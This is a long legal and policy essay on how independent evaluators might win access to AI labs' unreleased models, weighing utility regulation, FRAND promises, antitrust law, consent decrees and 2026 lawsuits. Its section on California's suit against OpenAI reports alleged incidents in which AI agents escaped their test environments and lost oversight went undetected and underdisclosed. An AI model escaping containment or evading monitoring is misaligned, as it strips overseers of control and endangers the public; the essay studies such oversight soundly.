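In the test case, much would depend on whether the model with minimal safeguards already existed. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that the 1996 Act required telephone companies to share their existing networks, but not to build better ones for competitors. Under a similar law, an evaluator could ask for the model with minimal safeguards if the lab's own staff were already testing it. Otherwise, the lab could argue that the evaluator was asking for a new product.

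### Regulating AI like a utility

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes applying the law of networks, platforms and utilities to parts of the AI industry. Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argue that a few companies control the technology on which the many applications depend. Their proposed tools include separating businesses that a company now runs together, requiring open access on equal terms, regulating prices, and making systems work with one another. They also consider public options, which are services that the government itself provides.

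They expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought after the harm. The telephone record partly supports this. Carter's antitrust suit had to wait for the regulator, and the government's suit against AT&T took more than nine years to break up the company. But the 1996 Act set its rules in advance, and the courts took about as long to settle what those rules meant.

Narechania and Sitaraman reject the objection that AI moves too fast to regulate, arguing that the industry's basic structure is fairly stable even as its products improve. This is a good answer for a start-up that buys computing power from one of three large cloud companies or builds its product on a lab's model, but it is less convincing for an evaluator, who needs access to each new model as it comes out.

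An equal-access rule of this kind, like the Vanderbilt proposal for AI neutrality, would help researchers mainly as customers. Price regulation could make their large experiments cheaper, and the government could open a public model to outside study. But none of these measures would normally give anyone a right to examine a lab's unreleased model.

The 1982 decree let the Justice Department interview the companies' staff and copy their records to check compliance, a power closer to what an evaluator needs. Long-distance carriers had no such right, and the department could not normally share its findings with anyone outside the executive branch and the FCC, except in legal proceedings.

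## Could labs be bound to fair and non-discriminatory access terms?

Labs could be bound to fair and non-discriminatory terms, but only if they had promised them. When patent owners make such promises, courts let companies enforce them even if those companies were not party to the promise. An evaluator relying on a lab's promise would not have to prove that the lab was a monopolist. But patent owners make these promises because they get something in return, and nobody offers labs anything comparable.

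### The bargain behind a FRAND promise

Technical standards such as Wi-Fi let products from different manufacturers work together. Standards often include patented inventions, and once a standard has spread, every manufacturer needs a licence to those patents. The patent owner could then charge far more than the invention was worth before the standard included it, a tactic known as hold-up. Many standards bodies therefore require patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. US courts often call these RAND terms, which means the same thing.

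The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets standards for video and telephone equipment, wants patents in its standards to be "accessible to everybody without undue constraints". A patent owner may refuse to promise to license a patent, but the ITU then leaves the technology out of the standard. An owner who promises gives up the chance of extreme royalties in exchange for a modest royalty on a very large number of products.

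AI labs have no equivalent of the ITU to make their promise to. The AI Evaluator Forum might take on that role, since its members want the access. The Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, dates from December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the non-profit that founded and chairs the Forum. Labs might prefer to make their promise to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That promise would be weaker, because the labs would control both sides of the contract, and the parties to a contract can usually change it until an outsider has relied on it.

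A lab's promise would also need more detail than a patent owner's, because a patent is already public and a licence only has to give permission, whereas a lab has to supply the access itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. A lab could promise qualified evaluators whatever access they need to check each safety claim it publishes. This would avoid the need for a fixed list of tools, but it would also give labs a reason to make fewer or weaker claims.

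A public pledge is no substitute for binding access terms. In September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for embedded evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November but did not mention the pledge in its announcement. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but found that the deals fell short of the pledge. An evaluator who had hoped for more access would have struggled to sue, because the pledge was not a contract.

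### What Microsoft could enforce

The leading US case on enforcement began in October 2010, when Motorola offered Microsoft licences to two sets of patents, one for the H.264 video standard and one for Wi-Fi. For each set, Motorola asked for 2.25% of the price of every product that used the patents, including Xbox consoles and, for video, computers running Windows. Microsoft sued, claiming that Motorola had broken its promises to the ITU and to the IEEE, the engineering body behind Wi-Fi. The 2015 appeal ruling, reproduced by WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency), describes what followed.

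The trial judge, James Robart, held that Motorola's promises were contracts with the standards bodies and that Microsoft could enforce them as a third-party beneficiary, meaning an outsider whom a contract is meant to benefit. He thought nobody could tell whether Motorola had broken its promise without knowing what a reasonable royalty was, so he heard eighteen witnesses and wrote a 207-page order setting one. On a console selling for $200, the difference looks like this:

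| Patents | Motorola's demand | Judge's rate | Top of judge's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.264 video | $4.50 | 0.555 cents | 16.389 cents |
| Wi-Fi | $4.50 | 3.71 cents | 19.5 cents |

Motorola had asked for about 800 times Judge Robart's rate for the video patents and 120 times his rate for Wi-Fi. Robart held that a first offer only had to be in good faith, so the high opening offer was not automatically a breach. But Motorola had also asked courts to block Microsoft's products, including in Germany, where Microsoft had its European distribution centre. A jury awarded Microsoft $14.52 million, mostly for the cost of moving that centre to the Netherlands, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict.

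An evaluator could sue in the same way if a lab had made its promise to a suitable body. The contract should expressly allow evaluators to enforce it, since commercial contracts often rule out claims by third parties.

Judges would find it harder to set a reasonable price for model use than for patents. Robart could look at what groups of patent owners charged for similar licences. A court could start from a released model's list price, but an unreleased model has none, and the terms on which labs admit evaluators are mostly private. A court might settle on the cost of the computing plus a share of the cost of a secure place to work. Computing on the scale OpenAI gave the August investigators would be a trivial expense for a lab but a large one for a small non-profit.

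For groups that want to use models at scale, access would depend mostly on price. Large experiments, unlike patent licences, use up computing capacity the lab could otherwise sell, so a "reasonable" price would probably be close to the market price. The FRAND promise would then give these groups access but no discount.

### Negotiating without the model

In *Huawei v. ZTE* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice set out how the two sides should negotiate. Huawei owned a patent needed for 4G and had promised FRAND licences to ETSI, the European telecoms standards body. It asked a German court to stop ZTE from selling equipment that used the patent. The Court held that a dominant owner who has made such a promise may abuse its position by seeking an injunction of this kind. To avoid that, the parties should go through these steps:

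1. The owner tells the manufacturer which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The manufacturer says that it is willing to take a FRAND licence.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer, with the royalty and the way it calculated it.
4. The manufacturer answers promptly and in good faith, and makes a written counter-offer if it does not accept.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, a manufacturer already using the patent provides security for payment, such as a bank guarantee.

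The two sides can also agree to let an independent third party set the royalty.

Some of this would help evaluators. An evaluator could begin its request by naming the model, the tests it wants to run and its security arrangements. A duty to reply with specific written terms would then make it harder for the lab to stall for months without refusing, as it can now.

But the steps depend on the manufacturer already having the technology. ZTE could read the 4G standard and build equipment without Huawei's permission, and Microsoft kept selling consoles throughout its dispute, which took almost three years to reach a verdict. The patent owner is the one waiting for money while the parties argue. An evaluator, however, can't start until the lab gives it access, so the lab loses nothing by delaying, and the delay may last until after the model's release. A FRAND promise for AI would therefore need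 short deadlines, and access on provisional terms while someone independent settled the rest.

### Qualified applicants and friendly evaluators

Anyone willing to pay a fair royalty can claim a licence on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. No lab could responsibly offer a model with minimal safeguards to everyone who would pay, so someone would have to decide which applicants were competent, secure and independent enough. That person could favour friendly evaluators before any rule against discrimination applied.

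AEF-1 is an obvious starting point for judging independence, but it has critics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's twelve member organisations are closely tied to the AI industry through their donors and staff. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), lists gaps in AEF-1. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs at a lab, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard does not expressly bar control by one of the lab's competitors. The post gives an invented example of an evaluator who writes a favourable report because he hopes for a job and another invitation. This is not evidence that any real evaluator has done so, but the gaps are worth closing before the standard is used to decide who has a legal right to access.

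Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop the hope of future access from shaping a current evaluation. A FRAND promise could help with this, because an evaluator entitled to come back would have less reason to please the lab, but it would not address the influence of possible job offers.

How much a non-discrimination duty would help researchers depends on what "non-discriminatory" means. In *Unwired Planet* (2020), the UK Supreme Court gave the word a fairly mild meaning. Unwired Planet, which owned telecoms patents, had licensed them cheaply to Samsung when it badly needed money, and Huawei wanted the same rate. The Court held that a patent owner must offer everyone in the market fair terms based on the value of the patents, not on who the customer is, but need not give everyone the lowest rate it has ever accepted. ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, had considered requiring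 owners to match their lowest rate and decided against it.

On this reading, a lab would have to offer a standard package to every qualified evaluator and could not give critics a worse one. It could still give evaluators it favours extra computing power, more time with staff or an earlier start. Evaluators who get these extras will write better-informed reports, which the public may reasonably trust more.

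A stricter promise would let every qualified evaluator claim the best terms given to anyone, but the lab might then give everyone less. Anthropic might not have hosted six METR staff if a dozen other organisations could have demanded the same. A sensible compromise would require equal terms only where unequal treatment does the most harm, such as which version of the model evaluators get, when they get it and what they may publish. Evaluators would also need to see one another's terms to tell whether the lab had kept its promise.

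### A broken promise is not automatically monopolisation

US antitrust law adds little to a FRAND promise. Qualcomm makes chips for mobile phones and owns many patents that phone standards require. It had promised FRAND licences but would license only phone makers, not rival chip makers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued, and in 2019 a trial judge ordered Qualcomm to license its rivals.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), holding that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license competitors. Unlike the ski company in *Aspen Skiing*, Qualcomm had not given up profits to hurt a rival. Licensing phone makers was more profitable, and Qualcomm treated all its rivals alike. The court thought contract and patent law offered the right remedies even if Qualcomm had broken its promises to the standards bodies. An earlier ruling against Qualcomm by another appeals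 court left room for an antitrust claim where a patent owner deliberately deceives a standards body to get its patent into a standard, but the FTC had not shown that Qualcomm did this.

European law is more favorable to those seeking access. In *Huawei v. ZTE*, the Court held that a FRAND promise creates legitimate expectations, so a dominant patent owner's refusal to license can be an abuse. But it is doubtful that any lab is currently dominant.

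The evaluator in the test case would usually do better to sue under contract law than antitrust law. It would have to show that the lab had promised access to unreleased models and versions with minimal safeguards, that the evaluator met the qualifying standard, and that the lab had refused it the promised terms. It would not have to prove market shares or antitrust injury.

The remedy is less certain. Courts normally award money for a broken contract, and a non-profit that has lost the chance to write a report may have lost very little money. A judge can order a party to perform its contract when money is inadequate, and there is a good argument for doing so here because access to a different model would not be a substitute. But judges dislike orders they would have to supervise for months. Evaluators would be better protected by a promise that sent disputes to a technically qualified arbitrator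 with power to order access than by one that left them to sue.

### What could give labs a reason to promise?

FRAND terms bind only companies that have promised to offer them. A standards body can press patent holders for that promise because manufacturers can sometimes choose another technology before a standard is fixed. A lab doesn't need a standards body's approval to train a model, use it internally or sell it. A lab that promises access takes on costs and risks an embarrassing report, and its competitors may not make the same promise. Getting labs to promise access would therefore require some other outside pressure.

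Government purchasing is probably the most practical way to bind labs to such terms. A government could buy models only from labs that had promised to give qualified evaluators access, and the condition could cover a lab's internal models as well as the ones it sells. The leading labs compete closely, so few would want to lose a large customer to a rival. But a lab could give up the contracts if the condition became too burdensome, and the agency might waive the condition to get the best model.

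The contract would also have to give evaluators the right to sue. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let a county's health clinics enforce price ceilings in agreements between drug makers and the federal government, although the ceilings existed to benefit such clinics. The agreements carried out a statute that gave the clinics no right to sue, and the Court would not let them sue under the agreements instead.

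Insurers have a different motive. They may have to pay for a lab's accidents, so they want to know how likely accidents are. American fire insurers supported independent testing of electrical goods in the 1890s for much the same reason. An insurer might refuse cover unless outsiders had tested the model, but it would want to choose the inspector and keep the report confidential. It would have no particular reason to insist on access for every qualified evaluator, and a rich lab could go without the insurance.

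The Frontier Model Forum could require its members to promise external researchers access as a condition of membership. Members already share some safety information and support outside research through a fund, but these benefits are currently too small to make a reluctant lab accept much. Members would also be writing the requirement for themselves, and a lab that disliked it could leave.

### Promising together

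A lab that worries about being the only one to give critics access might promise access if its rivals did too. But a joint promise by competitors could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the same rule an evaluator might use to challenge a boycott.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Nicholas Felstead argues that most safety cooperation would probably survive an antitrust lawsuit, and that labs avoid it mainly because they cannot be sure. He considers agreements that restrict output the riskiest. Under one plan he examines, every lab would hire the same outside auditor, and if one lab's model failed the auditor's tests, all the labs would pause some of their work. Each lab would sign its own contract with the auditor, but Felstead warns that a court could still treat the plan as a joint limit on output, because one lab's failed test would hold back other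 labs' products. Using an independent auditor and objective tests would help the labs argue that a court should apply the rule of reason rather than condemn the plan automatically.

A joint promise to admit evaluators is much safer than that, since every lab could go on building and selling as before. It would become riskier if the labs added certain terms:

- A common price for evaluators' access could look like price-fixing. Standards bodies generally leave royalties to separate negotiations, partly for this reason.
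- A shared list of approved evaluators could lead to a boycott claim like the one NSS Labs brought.
- An agreement to delay any model until an evaluator had cleared it would restrict output.
- Evaluators who moved between labs might carry release dates or product plans with them.

The labs could reduce the risk by having an independent body write the promise and each signing it separately, without making their signatures conditional on the others'. The US law that shields standards bodies from automatic condemnation, which came up in the NSS case, also lets a body that notifies the government limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. Felstead suggests exploring whether a shared auditor could count as such a body. But the protection does not extend to the companies that take part in standards bodies, so the labs would still be exposed.

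The labs could also ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed plan. Such letters do not bind later officials or private plaintiffs. In 2015 the department told the IEEE that it did not plan to challenge a new patent policy explaining what a reasonable royalty meant. In 2020, under a different administration, it sent a second letter qualifying the first.

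### The September lawsuit and the waiver

Private plaintiffs can sue quickly. On 12 September, Amodei called for labs to slow the pace of AI development, in the same essay that promised access for embedded evaluators. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the call. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made subscriptions less valuable.

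In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own words, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies made and confirmed their agreement in public. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew about the antitrust risk and went ahead.

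The court would have to decide whether public statements like these amount to an agreement. The plaintiffs' theory would not easily cover a promise to admit evaluators, because outside testing does not make a subscription worse unless it delays a release. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also accept that each company may slow down on its own. Still, a cautious lawyer would now advise a lab to announce its access promise alone and to limit any praise for a competitor's promise.

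Few people outside the labs support a broad antitrust waiver. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Narrower ideas have done slightly better. Senators tried to add a limited exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

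Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought a standards body could handle safety concerns under existing law. Another pointed out that courts may not be allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work. Labs defending a joint access promise should therefore not rely on safety alone, but argue that independent tests benefit competition by helping customers compare models.

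An access promise probably needs no waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves the labs more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. But the labs want a waiver, which could give the government leverage. Congress could protect safety talks only for labs that make an access promise evaluators can enforce, and withdraw the protection from any lab that breaks its promise. That would come closer to the ITU's bargain than anything the labs have been offered. It would also require Congress to pass an exemption that the administration regards as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

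## Could a consent decree require a lab to admit outside researchers?

A consent decree could require a lab to admit outside researchers if someone had already sued the lab over related conduct and the lab agreed to the terms. Nobody would have to prove that the lab was a monopolist. But the government usually keeps the power to enforce a decree it has negotiated. Past decrees have also mostly opened companies to competitors, or to monitors who reported in private. As of December 2026, the most likely source of an access decree is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, though a settlement there would more naturally create a safety monitor than a general right of access for researchers.

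### From complaint to contempt

A consent decree starts with a complaint, in which a government agency or a private plaintiff alleges that a company broke the law and explains how. The two sides may settle after years of litigation or before it starts. If they settle before, the agency files the complaint and the settlement on the same day. The company normally admits nothing. A judge then signs the settlement, which makes it a court order.

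When the Justice Department settles a civil antitrust case, a 1974 law called the Tunney Act requires it to publish the proposed decree and explain the likely effect on competition. The public has 60 days to comment, the department must reply, and the judge decides whether the decree is in the public interest. Safety researchers could ask for an access term during the comment period, but they would probably not get one. The judge can reject a decree but cannot rewrite it. In 1995 a federal appeals court overruled a judge who had rejected a settlement with Microsoft partly because it did not cover practices he had read about in a book. The court held that a judge may not reject a decree for leaving out conduct the government never alleged.

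The Tunney Act does not cover settlements by states. It also does not cover the Federal Trade Commission's administrative orders, which the commission itself usually approves after 30 days of public comment. A company that breaks one of those orders faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

If a company disobeys a consent decree, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it for every day it refuses to comply. The government must show that the company broke a clear command, though it does not have to prove the original case. A duty to give "reasonable access" might therefore be hard to enforce. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order telling LabMD, a medical testing company, to make its data security reasonable, because the order did not say what the company had to do. A decree on AI would need to specify which versions of a model evaluators get and how soon.

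### Broad terms, few enforcers

A consent decree can go further than a verdict. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued the city over discrimination in promotions, and the city agreed to a decree reserving some promotions for minority candidates. The firefighters' union objected that the civil rights statute did not let a judge order this for people who had not suffered discrimination. The Supreme Court upheld the decree, holding that a decree may give "broader relief than the court could have awarded after a trial" because the parties' agreement creates the obligation.

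The Court said a consent decree must settle a dispute the issuing court has power to hear, fall within the general scope of the complaint, and further the aims of the law on which the complaint is based. It cannot impose duties on anyone who has not agreed to them. A lab accused of misleading the public about safety could therefore agree to independent tests that no judge would have imposed, but its competitors could still refuse them.

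A lab might accept such terms to avoid a worse remedy, or to keep its internal documents out of a public trial. Federal antitrust law adds a reason to settle early, because private plaintiffs suing for damages can use a judgment the government wins at trial as evidence, but generally cannot use a consent decree entered before any testimony is taken.

Even if a lab signs a consent decree that requires it to admit outside researchers, the researchers may be unable to enforce it. *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) arose from an antitrust decree that required a trading-stamp company to offer cheap shares to shops that had used its stamps. One shop claimed that the company had made its prospectus too pessimistic to discourage the shops from buying. The Supreme Court rejected the shop's claim under securities law and said that outsiders cannot enforce a consent decree "even though they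 were intended to be benefited by it".

Lower courts have softened this a little. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit let Arizona prisoners enforce a decree written for prisoners' benefit, although they had not been parties to it. But in *Rafferty v. NYNEX* (1995), which concerned the 1982 Bell decree, the federal appeals court in Washington held that only the parties can enforce a government decree unless it states otherwise. A decree meant to help evaluators should therefore state that they can enforce it and which court or arbitrator they should go to.

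### Bell's patents

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications. It also had to license its roughly 7,800 existing patents, including patents on the transistor, without charging royalties. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents.

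Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues measured the effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). They compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents with citations to similar patents that the decree did not cover. Citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% in the first five years. Young and small companies accounted for much of the increase. But the researchers found no effect in telecommunications, where AT&T still controlled the market and could shut competitors out in other ways.

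That is good evidence that compulsory access can help outsiders do new work, and that it helps less when the owner can still block them in other ways. A lab forced to admit an evaluator, for example, could still keep it away from knowledgeable staff. The Bell decree was also easy to run, because a company needed only permission to use a patent and nobody had to supervise AT&T's engineers while they prepared the technology for outsiders.

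### Microsoft's protocols and source code

The Microsoft case required much more supervision. In 2001 an appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but set aside an order to split the company in two. Microsoft then settled with the Justice Department and nine states, and the settlement became a court judgment in November 2002. Microsoft had to disclose the interfaces that its own browser and similar programs used to work with Windows. It also had to license, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with Microsoft's server software.

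The judgment created a technical committee of three software experts. Microsoft chose one, the government plaintiffs chose another, and those two picked the third. Microsoft paid the committee and gave it office space. Under a confidentiality agreement, the members could interview employees, inspect records and read the Windows source code. Conflict-of-interest rules restricted their work for Microsoft and its competitors. Similar rules would address one of the AI labs' main worries about embedded evaluators.

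This committee is the closest antitrust precedent for an embedded evaluator, and it shows that a large software company can let outsiders see its most valuable code for years. But the committee checked compliance for the government and had no right to publish what it found. The judgment also barred using its findings as evidence in enforcement proceedings. The public followed its work mainly through status reports the parties filed with the judge.

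The protocol licences did less for competition than their supporters had hoped, and few licensees released products that threatened Windows. Microsoft's technical documentation was so poor that in 2006 the company agreed to rewrite it, and the court kept parts of the judgment in force until May 2011, three and a half years longer than planned. Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, describe the licensing duty as by far the hardest part of the judgment to carry out.

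An AI lab could cause similar delays without openly defying a decree. An evaluator might receive a model promptly and then wait weeks for working tools or an explanation of how staff had tested it. The committee could at least detect such problems because it had its own engineers to test the documentation.

### Flight search and web search

In 2011 the Justice Department let Google buy ITA, which licensed airfare search software to travel websites, on condition that Google continue the licensing for five years. Google had to offer commercially reasonable terms, keep funding the software's development, and submit some fee disputes to arbitration. The decree also covered InstaSearch, a product ITA was still developing and had not yet sold. This is a useful precedent for the test case because a company agreed to supply outsiders with something unreleased. However, the websites would receive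 the product only once it was finished, whereas an evaluator wants to see a model before it is ready.

The decree protected travel sites from losing a supplier while they looked for alternatives. After it expired, Google closed a version of the service that smaller developers used, but larger customers kept theirs. A decree guaranteeing access to frontier models would need to last longer, or at least until the next law or settlement replaced it.

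The Google search case produced a judgment after a trial. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he ordered it to give "qualified competitors" a snapshot of part of its search index and some data on how users interact with results. He also ordered Google to supply them with search results for a limited time. A technical committee would help set the security standards these competitors must meet. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data-sharing duties during the appeal. The government plaintiffs cross-appealed weeks later.

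Mehta's approach would suit AI evaluators in one respect. A court sets the conditions for receiving sensitive material and experts help check who meets them, so the company cannot limit access to recipients it favors. But only competitors qualify, so someone who wanted the same data to study how Google's rankings affect elections would be excluded, however good their security was.

### The FTC's outside assessors

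Consumer-protection cases don't depend on competition, so they might suit safety researchers better. Since 2011 the FTC has settled several privacy and security cases by requiring the company to hire an outside assessor to review its practices, typically every two years for 20 years. Google, Facebook and Twitter accepted such orders.

The early assessments had a poor record. PwC, the accounting firm, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that the data of millions of users had passed to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, argued that such assessments often relied on what a company's managers said about their own controls. The company chose and paid the assessor, and the public usually saw only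 a redacted version of the assessment. Twitter had assessments too, and in 2022 it paid $150 million to settle claims that it had broken its order by using phone numbers collected for account security to target advertising.

The FTC tightened the terms in its 2019 settlement with Facebook, which also included a $5 billion penalty. The commission now had to approve the assessor, who had to gather and test evidence without relying mainly on management's word. These changes seem to have helped, since the FTC reported in 2023 that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme.

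A similar order could make an AI lab pay for independent checks of its safety claims. Most researchers would still lack access, since one approved firm would do the work and report to the lab and the commission. Bak-Coleman's worry about evaluators who hope for another invitation would also apply to a firm that hoped to keep a 20-year contract.

### Facebook and the New York University researchers

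An order written to protect the public can also give a company an excuse to keep researchers out. Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues at New York University built Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to send them the advertisements they saw on Facebook, to study political advertising and misinformation. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that they stop collecting data this way. In August 2021 it disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its platform, saying it did so in line with its privacy programme under the FTC order.

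Two days later Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not bar "exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest". Facebook had already conceded that the order did not force it to suspend the researchers. But the order gave the researchers no right to get their accounts back, and the letter did not restore them.

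A safety decree could also give a lab grounds to refuse outside researchers. Suppose a court ordered a lab to keep unauthorised people away from its most dangerous models. The lab could cite that order when it turned an evaluator away, and its argument would be more plausible than Facebook's. The decree would need to state that approved safety testing is compatible with the security terms, and set out how an evaluator can get approval.

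Some state settlements have served researchers better. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the cigarette makers, which ended consumer fraud and other claims, required them to keep open a public depository of internal documents the state had obtained for trial. Scholars used those documents to trace what the companies had known about addiction and disease, and a university archive in San Francisco now holds more than 14 million tobacco industry documents. A lab could agree to a similar depository for its incident reports. Researchers couldn't use the reports to test a new model, but sharing them would cost little and every researcher could read the same ones.

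### What California wants from OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community.

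California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, missed signs that they had escaped, and misled people about its precautions. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of its agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Attorney General Rob Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

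OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. It said that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it will continue to work with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also asks for restitution, the surrender of profits, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the penalties would be trivial, at most $400,000 for the two defendants together. They could be far larger if it counted misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after counting its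 misleading marketing communications about pelvic implants separately. The possibility of larger penalties gives the state some leverage in a settlement.

The nuisance claim is less certain. Cities and counties in California used public nuisance law to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but a California judge rejected a similar claim against opioid makers in 2021. OpenAI may therefore prefer to wait for early rulings before offering much.

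### Would access for researchers fit?

An outside monitor would fit California's complaint well. If OpenAI failed to notice that its agents had escaped, it makes sense for someone else to check its test environments and monitoring. A requirement to publish the monitor's findings would fit too, since the state says OpenAI misled the public. The monitor would need to see internal models, because the alleged danger arose before release.

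A right for any qualified researcher to study OpenAI's models is less closely connected to the complaint, but a settlement could probably include it under *Local No. 93* or similar reasoning in state court. The state would argue that a single monitor can miss what several teams with different methods would find. Cheap computing for outside safety experiments would be harder to connect to the complaint, though the state could perhaps justify it as a fund to help reduce the danger OpenAI had created.

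The evaluator wants a model with its safeguards minimised, but a settlement might restrict that version because California criticises OpenAI for deliberately omitting or removing protections while it trains and tests models. The parties could still allow testing by requiring staff and outsiders to do all work on such models in the same secured environment. An evaluator who worked there would add much less risk than one who received a copy.

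On the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The simplest settlement would turn those agreements into duties a court could enforce and extend them to future models. OpenAI would be promising what it had already decided to do, but it could no longer quietly let the agreements lapse. The state would still have to negotiate over publication and who chooses the next assessors.

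Bonta would probably seek information for his own office before seeking anything for researchers. His office would also enforce the settlement. California law allows a further penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, as well as contempt. If OpenAI refused an evaluator access, the evaluator would have to persuade the attorney general to act, unless the settlement gave evaluators their own right to enforce it.

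### The 2025 agreements on OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta has negotiated with OpenAI before. The company began as a charity registered in Delaware and based in California, so both states' attorneys general had a say when it reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In October 2025 Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said in a statement that she did not object, subject to conditions.

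The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and the power to appoint its directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general before certain major changes to its governance.

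These terms give outside researchers nothing directly. The committee consists of OpenAI's own directors, who can keep what they learn to themselves. The agreements are not consent decrees, so a state that thought OpenAI had broken one would have to go to court before a judge could order anything. Still, they show that a state can obtain promises from a lab about its internal decisions without winning a lawsuit. A later agreement could require the committee to hear from independent evaluators before it approves a release.

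### Florida, the FTC and the non-profits

Florida is asking for something close to compulsory outside oversight of OpenAI. Its June 2026 lawsuit against the company and Sam Altman mainly concerns ChatGPT's alleged harm to users and alleges deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). After a federal judge returned the case to state court, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked in September for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

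Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, quotes the motion's unusual argument that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", a reference to their public support for slower development. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). If the judge granted it, OpenAI would need an outside body to be involved before it could keep developing models, and would have a strong reason to settle on workable terms. But guardrails limit what a model or company does, and someone could supply them without giving outside researchers access.

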